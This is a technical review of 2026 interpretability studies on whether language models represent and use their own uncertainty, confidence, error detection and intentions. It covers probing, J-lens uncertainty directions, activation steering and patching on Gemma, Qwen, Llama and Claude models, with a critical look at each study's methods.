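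Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes for six states, including one they call self-assessed capability. For this state, they put the same mathematics question after "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience" or "You are a small model that often makes mistakes", and the probe had to tell the two versions apart. The question's difficulty is the same in both versions. The best probes were right 80% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 100% of the time in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the larger model, accuracy was already 90% after the first layer, before the model has done much computation that could produce a self-assessment, so the probe may simply be detecting the words of the prompt.

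Steering Qwen3-14B along this direction raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25% to 44%. Li, Bai and colleagues describe adding the direction, subtracting it and leaving the model unsteered, but they don't describe steering along a different direction, so it's unclear whether that would have raised accuracy less. The prompts assign the model the role of an expert or a beginner, so the result is also closer to research on personas than to research on confidence in an answer.

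### The J-space

The probes described so far all need labelled examples. A newer approach starts from the words a model could use to describe its state. It builds on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). For every token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that token, immediately or later.

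To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final-layer vectors into token scores gives a direction for each token. Averaging matters because a direction might make the model say "unclear" in one sentence only by accident, while the averaged direction reflects a general tendency to say it.

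The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues present evidence that models can report and reason with the concepts found there, while much of their other processing can't be reported. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

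### Four kinds of uncertainty

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to divide uncertainty into four kinds: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They took 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty from published lists. A separate language model sorted the words into the four kinds, placing "unclear" under ambiguity, "unknown" under incompleteness, "contradictory" under conflicting evidence and "doubtful" under general uncertainty. For each kind, they averaged the J-lens directions of the uncertainty words and subtracted the average for the certainty words. They then adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles to one another. The method doesn't require training on correct or incorrect answers.

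Because the researchers chose the categories themselves, they checked whether a model makes similar distinctions. They wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each kind of uncertainty, avoiding words for uncertainty. One pair mentions two vans, then says that "it" was three-quarters full in the uncertain version and that "the morning van" was in the clear version. In another pair, two documents give different opening balances for an account in the uncertain version and the same balance in the clear version. The researchers subtracted Qwen3.5-27B's activations on the clear version from those on the uncertain version and decoded the difference with the J-lens. Out of 248,320 tokens, "ambiguous" ranked second for ambiguity and "controversial" ranked second for conflicting evidence. Random directions matched no token nearly as well.

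But the model's own distinctions are less sharp than the four categories. "Controversial" also appeared among the top words for ambiguity, and the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65. The right angles in U-Space come from its construction, so they aren't evidence that the model represents these kinds of uncertainty separately.

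The method measures how far a token's activations point along each of the four directions and rescales the four numbers so that their squares sum to 1. It then replaces each number x with ln(1 + e²ˣ), which is always positive. A token that points only towards ambiguity gets 2.13 for ambiguity and 0.69 for each of the others, so ambiguity makes up just 51% of the total even in this extreme case. The method can also combine the four values into one alignment score, the square root of the sum of their squares. This score is 2.63 for a token that points equally towards all four kinds and 0.63 for one that points equally away from them.

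In one example, Qwen3.5 answers the question "Was Hamlet left-handed, and did he love Ophelia?" The tokens saying that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness are labelled mainly as incompleteness, and those affirming his love despite his cruelty are labelled mainly as conflicting evidence. Other labels are harder to interpret, such as general uncertainty on the final "her". Braun and colleagues illustrate the labels with individual answers and don't report how often they match a human reader's, so the token-by-token labels are better treated as a source of hypotheses.

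### Testing U-Space by prediction and steering

The researchers tested the overall measure more thoroughly. They multiplied the alignment score at the end of the model's reasoning by the average entropy over the reasoning, and checked how well the product separated wrong answers from right ones. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small 1.1 each answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects, olympiad mathematics and trivia.

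Models tend to write longer reasoning when they get an answer wrong. Length alone predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.69, almost as well as the more elaborate methods. The researchers therefore divided the answers into ten groups of similar length and scored each group separately.

| AUROC among answers of similar length | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
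| Average entropy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Alignment score | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Alignment score × average entropy | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Combining the alignment score with entropy worked best in all three models, which suggests that the score contains information that entropy doesn't. But the improvement over the better of the two measures was small, and an AUROC of about 0.7 still means many mistakes. In Gemma, the combined measure worked equally well on the 77% of reasoning texts that contained none of the uncertainty words, so the score doesn't just count hedging words.

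Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so matching for length removes some of the influence of difficulty, but questions with equally long answers can still differ in difficulty. Braun and colleagues also didn't run the outside-reader test, which would check whether one model's alignment scores predict another model's errors.

The intervention test added one direction at a time to Qwen3.5's activations, either while the model read a question or for 50 tokens in the middle of its reasoning. The model began to hesitate, even on simple questions. The evidence is a set of individual examples, with no comparison to random directions. It also shares a weakness with Lindsey's imagined experiment with the word "love". The directions come from words such as "unclear" and were designed to capture what makes a model say those words, so some hesitant language is expected whether or not the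 model normally uses the directions to represent its own uncertainty.

### How well probes transfer to new kinds of question

A probe that had found a general signal of correctness should still work when the subject changes, but Cho and colleagues' probes mostly didn't. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 in eight models on science, common-sense and fact-checking questions (0.5 is chance). On HaluEval, a dataset with a different format, their average was between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. New probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 on it, but they used a direction almost unrelated to the one from TruthfulQA.

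The researchers infer that each dataset has a readable signal, but in a different direction. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth greatly improved the average in some models, from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral-7B. It barely helped the smallest GPT-2, which may be because of the model's size or because all the GPT-2 models were base models. The original failure is also consistent with the suspicion that a probe trained on misconceptions partly learns what misconceptions sound like.

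Braun and colleagues tested transfer with answers the models had written themselves. They trained several kinds of probe on one benchmark and applied them to the other three. The table compares a standard linear probe with one that uses only the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. As before, the answers compared are of similar length.

| AUROC | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
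|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, same benchmark | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, other benchmarks | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Difference of averages, same benchmark | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Difference of averages, other benchmarks | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| U-Space measure (no training on answers) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

On unfamiliar questions, the linear probe lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance in Gemma, about half in Qwen3.5 and over a third in Magistral. It had probably learned cues specific to each benchmark, such as which mathematical topics a model tends to get wrong, which don't help with trivia. The difference-of-averages probe is less able to fit such cues and lost much less of its advantage. The U-Space measure, which never used the benchmarks' answers, did better than either probe on these questions. On questions from the benchmark it was trained on, the linear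 probe was the best predictor in all three models.

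## Changing a model's confidence and watching what it does

A probe can detect uncertainty inside a model even if the model never uses that information, so researchers have also run intervention tests on confidence. In 2026, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and various colleagues published several such studies of how models state their confidence, decide not to answer and notice their own mistakes. Most of the interventions used one open model, Gemma 3 27B.

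### Two accounts of stated confidence

Suppose a model answers a trivia question and a user then asks how confident it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of how the model produces the rating. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, from the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result in its activations and retrieve it when asked.

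The prompt contained a question, the answer Gemma had produced in an earlier run, and a newline. Next came a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:". The two most important positions are the newline after the answer and the final colon, where Gemma produces its rating. Tokens can only attend to earlier tokens, so the activations at the newline can't depend on the request that follows. If changing those activations raises or lowers the rating as predicted, Gemma had begun to evaluate the answer before the request.

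Strictly, the experiments show what Gemma stores when it reads its answer back, not what happens while it writes the answer. Kumaran and colleagues point out that reading an answer produces the same activations as generating it, but this is only true if the preceding text is identical, and here it differed. The earlier prompt opened with the instructions about confidence, while the later one opened with a statement that the model would be shown an answer it had given before.

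### Steering, restoring and swapping activations

The researchers made a steering vector from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They subtracted the average activations for the low-rated answers from the average for the high-rated ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't reflect a difference between right and wrong answers. The dataset's answers also contained no hedging words such as "maybe".

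Adding the vector at the newline raised Gemma's confidence ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon had its largest effect in later layers, 30 to 35. One would expect this order if Gemma stores an evaluation at the newline and retrieves it at the colon. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline or at an earlier colon in the instructions. Steering at the last token of the answer did change the ratings, but this effect is harder to interpret because that token is part of the answer's content.

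The researchers then used patching to test whether the newline carries enough information to restore a rating. They replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the answer's content from Gemma's input. Gemma's ratings of answers it had been confident about fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the newline, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring those at the next token recovered none. Restoring those at the final colon at late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because Gemma's rating comes directly from that position.

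The recovery at the newline was partial, perhaps because the computation at every other position still used the damaged answer. Replacing the newline's activations with an average, while leaving the answer intact, also only partially disrupted the ratings. So the ratings depend partly on the newline, but Gemma can get some of the same information elsewhere.

The best evidence that the newline carries something specific to confidence comes from swapping activations between questions. The researchers took the newline's activations from one question (the donor) and inserted them into the run for another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's text unchanged. They matched donors and recipients on the length of the question and answer. Because any swap brings in content from another question, they compared high-confidence and low-confidence donors for the same recipients. For questions that Gemma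 had answered confidently, a low-confidence donor lowered the confidence rating more than another high-confidence donor did. High-confidence donors had the reverse effect on low-confidence recipients. The effects peaked at layer 26.

These results pass the intervention test, since the ratings moved in the predicted direction and the neighbouring token provides a good control. But they don't fully establish what the signal represents. Gemma is probably most confident about well-known subjects, so swapping a signal of how familiar the subject is would have much the same effects.

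### Tracing the route to the rating

The researchers next blocked attention between chosen positions, so that one could no longer take in information from the other. They mostly used a shorter prompt for these tests, which asked for a single digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often Gemma's rating changed.

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
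| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | About 10% | None stood out |
| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10% | None stood out |
| Final colon to the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The final colon gets its information from the newline, which got it from the answer several layers earlier. The model therefore doesn't seem to evaluate the answer at the final colon.

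With the original prompt, however, blocking the final colon from attending to the newline had no effect. Over a hundred tokens of instructions separate the two positions, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels through some of them. To test this, they blocked every later token from attending to the answer, which changed 70% of ratings. When they let only the newline attend to it, 40% changed.

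The remaining 40% could partly reflect an evaluation that Gemma computes when asked. Blocking the final colon shows that Gemma doesn't compute it at that position, but it might do so at tokens within the instructions by attending back to the answer. The researchers conclude that Gemma mainly retrieves a stored evaluation, but accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was weaker, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, was a partial exception. Restoring or swapping the newline's activations changed its ratings as expected, but replacing them with an average had no effect. Probes could also read Magistral's confidence from its reasoning, increasingly well towards the end, so the information could probably reach the final colon from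 there. The test was also harder to run on Magistral because it rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", leaving few low-confidence examples.

### What the stored signal measures

A model's rating might simply reflect how probable its answer's tokens were. To check, the researchers computed six measures from the probabilities Gemma had given those tokens, including the average, lowest and highest. Together, they explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the newline's activations explained a further 38%.

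The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering worked best. Probes could also read confidence from positions where steering had no effect. The figure therefore measures how much information about the rating is available at the newline, and Gemma may not use all of it.

The extra information also need not come from a separate evaluation. The probabilities of an answer's tokens can differ from the probability of the answer, as when a model is sure that 9 / 2 is 4.5 but unsure how to start the sentence. A rating that allowed for the different wordings would differ from the token probabilities even if the model hadn't judged the answer again.

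Kumaran and colleagues give another reason to think that the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it. The model predicts the first answer token at the colon just before the answer, so if the rating came from the same signals that produced the answer, changing the activations at the colon should change the rating. Steering, restoring and averaging those activations all had no effect on it. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the idea that the rating reuses those signals. But the model predicts each later answer token at the answer token before it, so signals from producing the rest of the answer could still reach the newline.

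A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), argues that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities reflect the evidence for the answer and whether it is correct. If so, stated confidence should help predict whether a model answers at all.

### Using confidence to decide whether to answer

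A model might state its confidence only because the statement sounds plausible. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* raises this concern about chatbots, which developers train to converse like people, and proposes tasks in which models can succeed by using internal signals without reporting them. Abstention can also test whether models use such signals, because a model that declines to answer has acted on its uncertainty without describing it.

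In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied abstention in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each.

| Phase | The model's options | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four answers | Measure confidence before abstention is possible |
| 2 | Four answers, or "5" to abstain | See whether confidence in phase 1 predicts abstention |
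| 3 | As in phase 2, while researchers steer the model's activations | See whether steering changes abstention |
| 4 | As in phase 2, with an instruction to abstain below a given confidence | See how the model combines its confidence with the instruction |

The main measure was calibrated confidence in the answer chosen in phase 1. To calculate it, the researchers divided the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant on a separate set of questions so that the probabilities would match the model's accuracy. They also asked each model to state its confidence.

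GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. It matters which questions the model declined, but the abstention rate itself means little, because the model was told in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer (they all had one) and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

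The researchers modelled the probability of abstaining as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(c − t))),

where c is calibrated confidence, t is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time and b is the slope. They report a threshold t of about 77% for GPT-4o. With their slope of −4.87, this gives a 70% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.6 and 35% at 0.9. GPT-4o's decisions were therefore gradual, without a sharp cut-off.

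The slope of −4.87 and the 77% threshold come from different fits. The slope comes from a fit that uses only confidence, which puts the threshold at 56%. The 77% matches a fuller fit that also includes other features of the questions.

| Fit | Slope | Threshold | Abstention at 0.6 | Abstention at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | −4.87 | 56% | 46% | 16% |
| Confidence and other features | −5.26 | About 77% | 71% | 34% |

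In every fit, abstention falls steeply as confidence rises, which is the main finding. The tipping point differs between fits, so the 77% shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of GPT-4o.

The researchers included the other features to test simpler explanations, namely that GPT-4o abstains on questions that are hard in general, on subjects with little relevant text in Wikipedia, or on certain topics and wordings. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o was right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these features. But the fuller fit still left much of what made GPT-4o abstain unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means that the predictors don't help and 1 means that they predict every decision.

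### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given percentage, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100. All four models abstained more often as this threshold rose. Each model also abstained less often, at a given threshold, on questions where its confidence in phase 1 had been higher. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

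T = 1.80c − 97.6,

with both T and c in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T = c. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the instructed threshold was only 46%. The equivalent figures were about 54% for Gemma and 76% for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, which came much closer to following the instruction.

These comparisons depend on the researchers' scale for confidence, which may differ from any scale the models use. To make the models' raw scores match their accuracy, the researchers had to divide DeepSeek's by 29.3 and GPT-4o's by 4.1. An imperfect conversion could therefore make a model look too cautious.

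The results also depend on which prompts and models the researchers kept. Gemma mostly didn't follow the original instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The experiments therefore show how confidence affects abstention in models that abstain fairly often, but are weaker evidence of how readily models abstain.

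Verbal confidence also predicted abstention. In all four models, adding it to calibrated confidence improved the predictions, even though verbal confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. This fits Kumaran's suggestion that a model's stated confidence is closer to a readiness to commit than to an estimate of accuracy.

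### Steering Gemma to answer or abstain

So far, the evidence that confidence affects abstention is mostly correlational. Phase 4 changed the instruction without directly changing the model's confidence. Phase 3 tried to change confidence directly by steering Gemma at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses an option.

Kumaran and colleagues ranked questions by a margin,

m = (highest confidence among the four answers) − (confidence in abstaining),

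and made a vector from 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one. Gemma had answered all of them correctly, and the researchers balanced the numbers of the chosen options. The vector therefore can't just encode correctness or a preference for answering "2", for example.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the extra questions it answered in the second case were harder for it.

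The vector clearly controls whether Gemma abstains, but it may not do so by changing Gemma's confidence in its answers. In the high-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 in the best answer and 0.12 in abstaining (option 5). In the low-margin group, it was 0.29 and 0.27. The margins differed by 0.50, of which 0.15 came from the abstain option. Part of the vector could therefore represent a preference for or against option 5, and adding that part would change abstention even if Gemma's confidence in the answers stayed the same.

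The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention passed through intermediate variables. Their main variable was the change in the margin m, which they call confidence redistribution, and it accounted for 67% of the effect. A change in how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence in its best answer accounted for 26%.

The 67% doesn't show what the vector represents. In these experiments, the software always picked the most probable option, so Gemma abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every answer, which is when the margin m was negative. Any steering that changes whether Gemma abstains therefore has to change the sign of m. A vector that only made the number 5 more probable would also produce a large effect through m.

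Steering towards high confidence raised the probability of Gemma's best answer, but this isn't decisive, for the same reason. The probabilities of the four answers and of abstaining must add up to 1. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37, the other three answers share 0.38, and abstaining has 0.25. If steering reduces only the preference for abstaining, and its probability falls to 0.10, the four answers share 0.90 instead of 0.75. The best answer rises to 0.37 × 0.90 / 0.75, or 0.44, although its probability relative to the other answers hasn't changed.

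The researchers' controls mainly address question difficulty. They compared each question with itself before and after steering. They also repeated the mediation analysis while controlling for how difficult each question was, first for GPT-4o and then for Gemma, and the share of the effect passing through the margin stayed at about 71%. So a stronger response to steering on easy questions doesn't explain the result. But none of these controls separates confidence in the answers from a preference for abstaining.

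Researchers could test this by making the steering vector from phase 1, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and checking whether it still changes abstention in phase 2. (Kumaran and colleagues made theirs from phase 2 because steering vectors usually work best in the context they come from.) They could also check whether steering changes the relative probabilities of the four answers, or whether it changes Gemma's stated confidence when Gemma doesn't have the option to abstain.

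The results from phases 1 and 2 don't have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before they added the option to abstain, and that measure still predicted abstention. Together with the steering result, these findings make it plausible that confidence helps cause abstention. The size of the steering effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the effect may come from a preference for option 5.

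The abstention results also seem to conflict with those on stated confidence, where steering just before the answer had no effect. In the abstention study, activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's verbal confidence and 58% in its calibrated confidence. The question format may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so Gemma can evaluate them before it chooses, whereas with an open question it has no complete answer to evaluate until it has written one. Abstaining is also one of the options Gemma chooses from at that token, so steering there can directly affect whether it abstains.

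### Detecting mistakes from the stored signal

A model that stores an evaluation after each answer might also use it to detect mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer.

Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different answer the second time. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model received no new information, and the software always picked the model's most probable token, so the improvement didn't come from random sampling.

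The researchers argue that a model couldn't detect its own errors using only the signal that selected the answer, because that signal always favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. This is too strong, because the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3 and be wrong seven times out of ten. A model could therefore detect some errors just by rejecting chosen answers that have a low probability.

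The data provide better support for a separate signal. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), while verbal confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.74. Asking Gemma how confident it is and asking it to judge its answer are much the same question, so some agreement between the two is expected. But because token probabilities did not predict the rejections, the result shows that Gemma's verdict depends on something else.

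A probe on the newline's activations predicted the verdict even better, with an AUROC of 0.96 among wrong answers. This measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how accurately a hidden detector identifies errors, since Gemma accepted most of its mistakes.

Patching tested whether the newline's information affects the verdict. The researchers measured error detection with d′, which is 0 when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and rises as it separates them better. Replacing the answer's input vectors with averages reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's original activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, a recovery of

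(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 74%.

Restoring the token after the newline had no effect at any layer, although probes could predict the verdict from there too.

However, Gemma's error detection barely changed when the researchers replaced only the newline's activations with an average. Doing the same to the answer's last token at layer 22 destroyed error detection. At layer 27, averaging that token alone left a d′ of 0.82, and averaging the newline as well reduced it to 0.31. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so the newline matters most when the answer's last token is damaged. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

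Kumaran and colleagues also claim that the newline shows which mistakes Gemma will be able to fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A probe on the newline predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while verbal confidence and the other behavioural measures were close to chance. The researchers checked that the probe added information beyond an estimate of whether Gemma knew the answer. An AUROC of 0.61 is still weak, though the probe did better in Qwen (0.77), and in Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (0.86). But the probe's directions for the two Gemma tasks were almost unrelated, so there is little sign of a general signal that a mistake can be fixed.

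Gemma evaluates other answers in a similar way. When the researchers gave it wrong answers that it hadn't written, its d′ ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. This suggests that the stored evaluation measures how well an answer fits the question, whoever wrote it. The lower d′ for Gemma's own answers doesn't show that it evaluates them more leniently, because its own mistakes are by definition answers that were plausible enough for it to give.

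## Testing whether models remember what they meant to say

Gemma 3 27B evaluates a finished answer in much the same way regardless of who wrote it, so the model can't use that evaluation to determine whether it wrote the words in its turn. It could use a record of what it was about to write. To look for such a record, researchers have put words in a model's turn, changed activations from before those words, and asked the model what happened.

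### Settling on a topic before the first word

Suppose a user asks a model to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". A model that predicts what people write should spread its probability over many foods, but a model that answers as the Assistant can pick one. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open prompts, asking for a food, a sport, a philosopher, an invention and so on, from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its base version. On all eight prompts, the post-trained model covered fewer topics than the base model and gave its most common topic more often.

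They call the spread over topics semantic entropy. For example, a hypothetical model that writes about pizza 90% of the time and apples 10% of the time has a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, while one that chooses equally among ten foods has 2.30 nats.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first token. The samples show that the prompt largely determines the topic, but this doesn't require a stored plan, because the model might always begin with the same few words and the topic might follow from them.

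### An opening that departs from the plan

The researchers paired each open prompt with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first words of the model's answer to the specific prompt ("Haggis is") and used them as a prefill for both prompts. The model would have written these words anyway after the specific prompt, but after the open prompt they force a topic that it probably wouldn't have chosen.

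The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open prompt in all eight domains, and the base model showed the reverse. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for the post-trained model, but this is probably a mistake, since the off-plan prefill raises entropy according to the abstract, section heading, figure caption and discussion. The paper's explanation of the base model's result also fits only this version. "Haggis is" narrows down what could follow an open question, which would lower the base model's entropy after the open prompt.

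The same prompts had opposite effects in the two models, so the result can't come only from open questions leaving more to write about. It could still come from surprise, because "Haggis is" is an unlikely start to an answer about any food, and surprising tokens raise this model's later entropy even when there is no plan for them to contradict.

### Changing what the model looks back at

For a more direct test, Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, check its answer for signs of a prefill and say whether there was one. The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values at the tokens of the user's question with those from the paired question.

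| What is in the assistant's turn after "Think of a food" | Verdict without patching | Verdict with the keys and values of "Describe haggis" |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice of food | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| An answer that starts with the prefill "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The patch worked even when the researchers applied it after the model had finished answering, just before it analysed its answer. This left the answer's text and activations unchanged, so the change in verdict came from information the model retrieved from the user's tokens while judging.

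False reports of a prefill appeared in all eight domains, though the researchers counted a domain if the patch worked from any of several starting points. Patching from the first generated token worked in five of the eight. They tested for missed prefills in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of these domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

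Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored at the user's tokens. But the patch also replaces the question. If Llama wrote about pizza and then attends to the keys and values of "Describe haggis", its answer no longer fits the question, and a prefill would be a reasonable explanation. If the answer begins with "Haggis is", the same patch makes it fit. Anyone who saw the specific question next to these answers could reach the same verdicts. A better test would use two open questions that name no food but usually lead the model to answers about different foods.

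The detection of prefills without patching is harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". Llama may have compared haggis with the food it would have chosen. It may also have detected the abrupt opening. In one unpatched example, its own answer to a similar prompt begins "The concept I've chosen to explain is", and a reader who knew this habit would also find "Haggis is" suspicious.

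The researchers also checked whether the verdict depends on the same representation of surprise that affects the model's entropy. At each layer, they split the patch's change to the attention output into the part along their directions for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict as it was without the patch, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. So Llama's explicit reports seem to use different information from its entropy response to its own text. This may be why perplexity had so little to do with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's claims of authorship. The result depends on how completely the researchers had found the directions for surprise.

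### Disowning an out-of-place word

Lindsey ran a similar experiment on Claude models, using prefills that were plainly out of place. The user showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and the user then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

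A model could judge whether it meant to say a prefilled word by rereading the sentence and considering what it would have said, or by looking up what it had been about to say. To distinguish between these methods, Lindsey injected the concept of the prefilled word, "bread", into the activations at the sentence's tokens, as if the model had already been thinking of it. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as intended.

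Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Injecting the concept of a different, random word reduced the disavowals less, so the effect depends on the match between the concept and the prefill.
- Injecting the right concept after the prefill, at the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. A general urge to talk about bread is therefore not enough.
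- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had simply overwritten it.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many older models. Lindsey ran the tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show how newer models behave.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a prefilled word, it also invented a reason for having thought of the word. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, it noticed that its reason was bizarre and withdrew it. Lindsey still counted such cases as acceptance, so the measured effect includes some claims that the model later withdrew.

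These results show that the model's verdict depends on activations from before the prefill, not only on the text. They are weaker evidence that those activations hold a plan to speak. An injection at the sentence's tokens could make the sentence seem to be about bread, so a model that reconsidered what it would have said would also arrive at "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention are ends of a spectrum, since a model can attend to anything in between.

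### Asking about the activations themselves

In another experiment, Lindsey has the model report directly on its activations. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

The yes-or-no question guards against the problem in Lindsey's "love" example, where a model names a concept only because the stimulation made the word likely. A model can answer "yes" after an injection and "no" in ordinary trials only if something in it responds to the presence of an injection. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

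At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In the rest, it didn't report the injection or failed in some other way. In one case, where the injected concept was the ocean, the model denied detecting a thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Other researchers have repeated the test on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, used Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts.

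| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Also named the concept | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 4 | 39% | – | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (base model) | 39.5–41.7% | – | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
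| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

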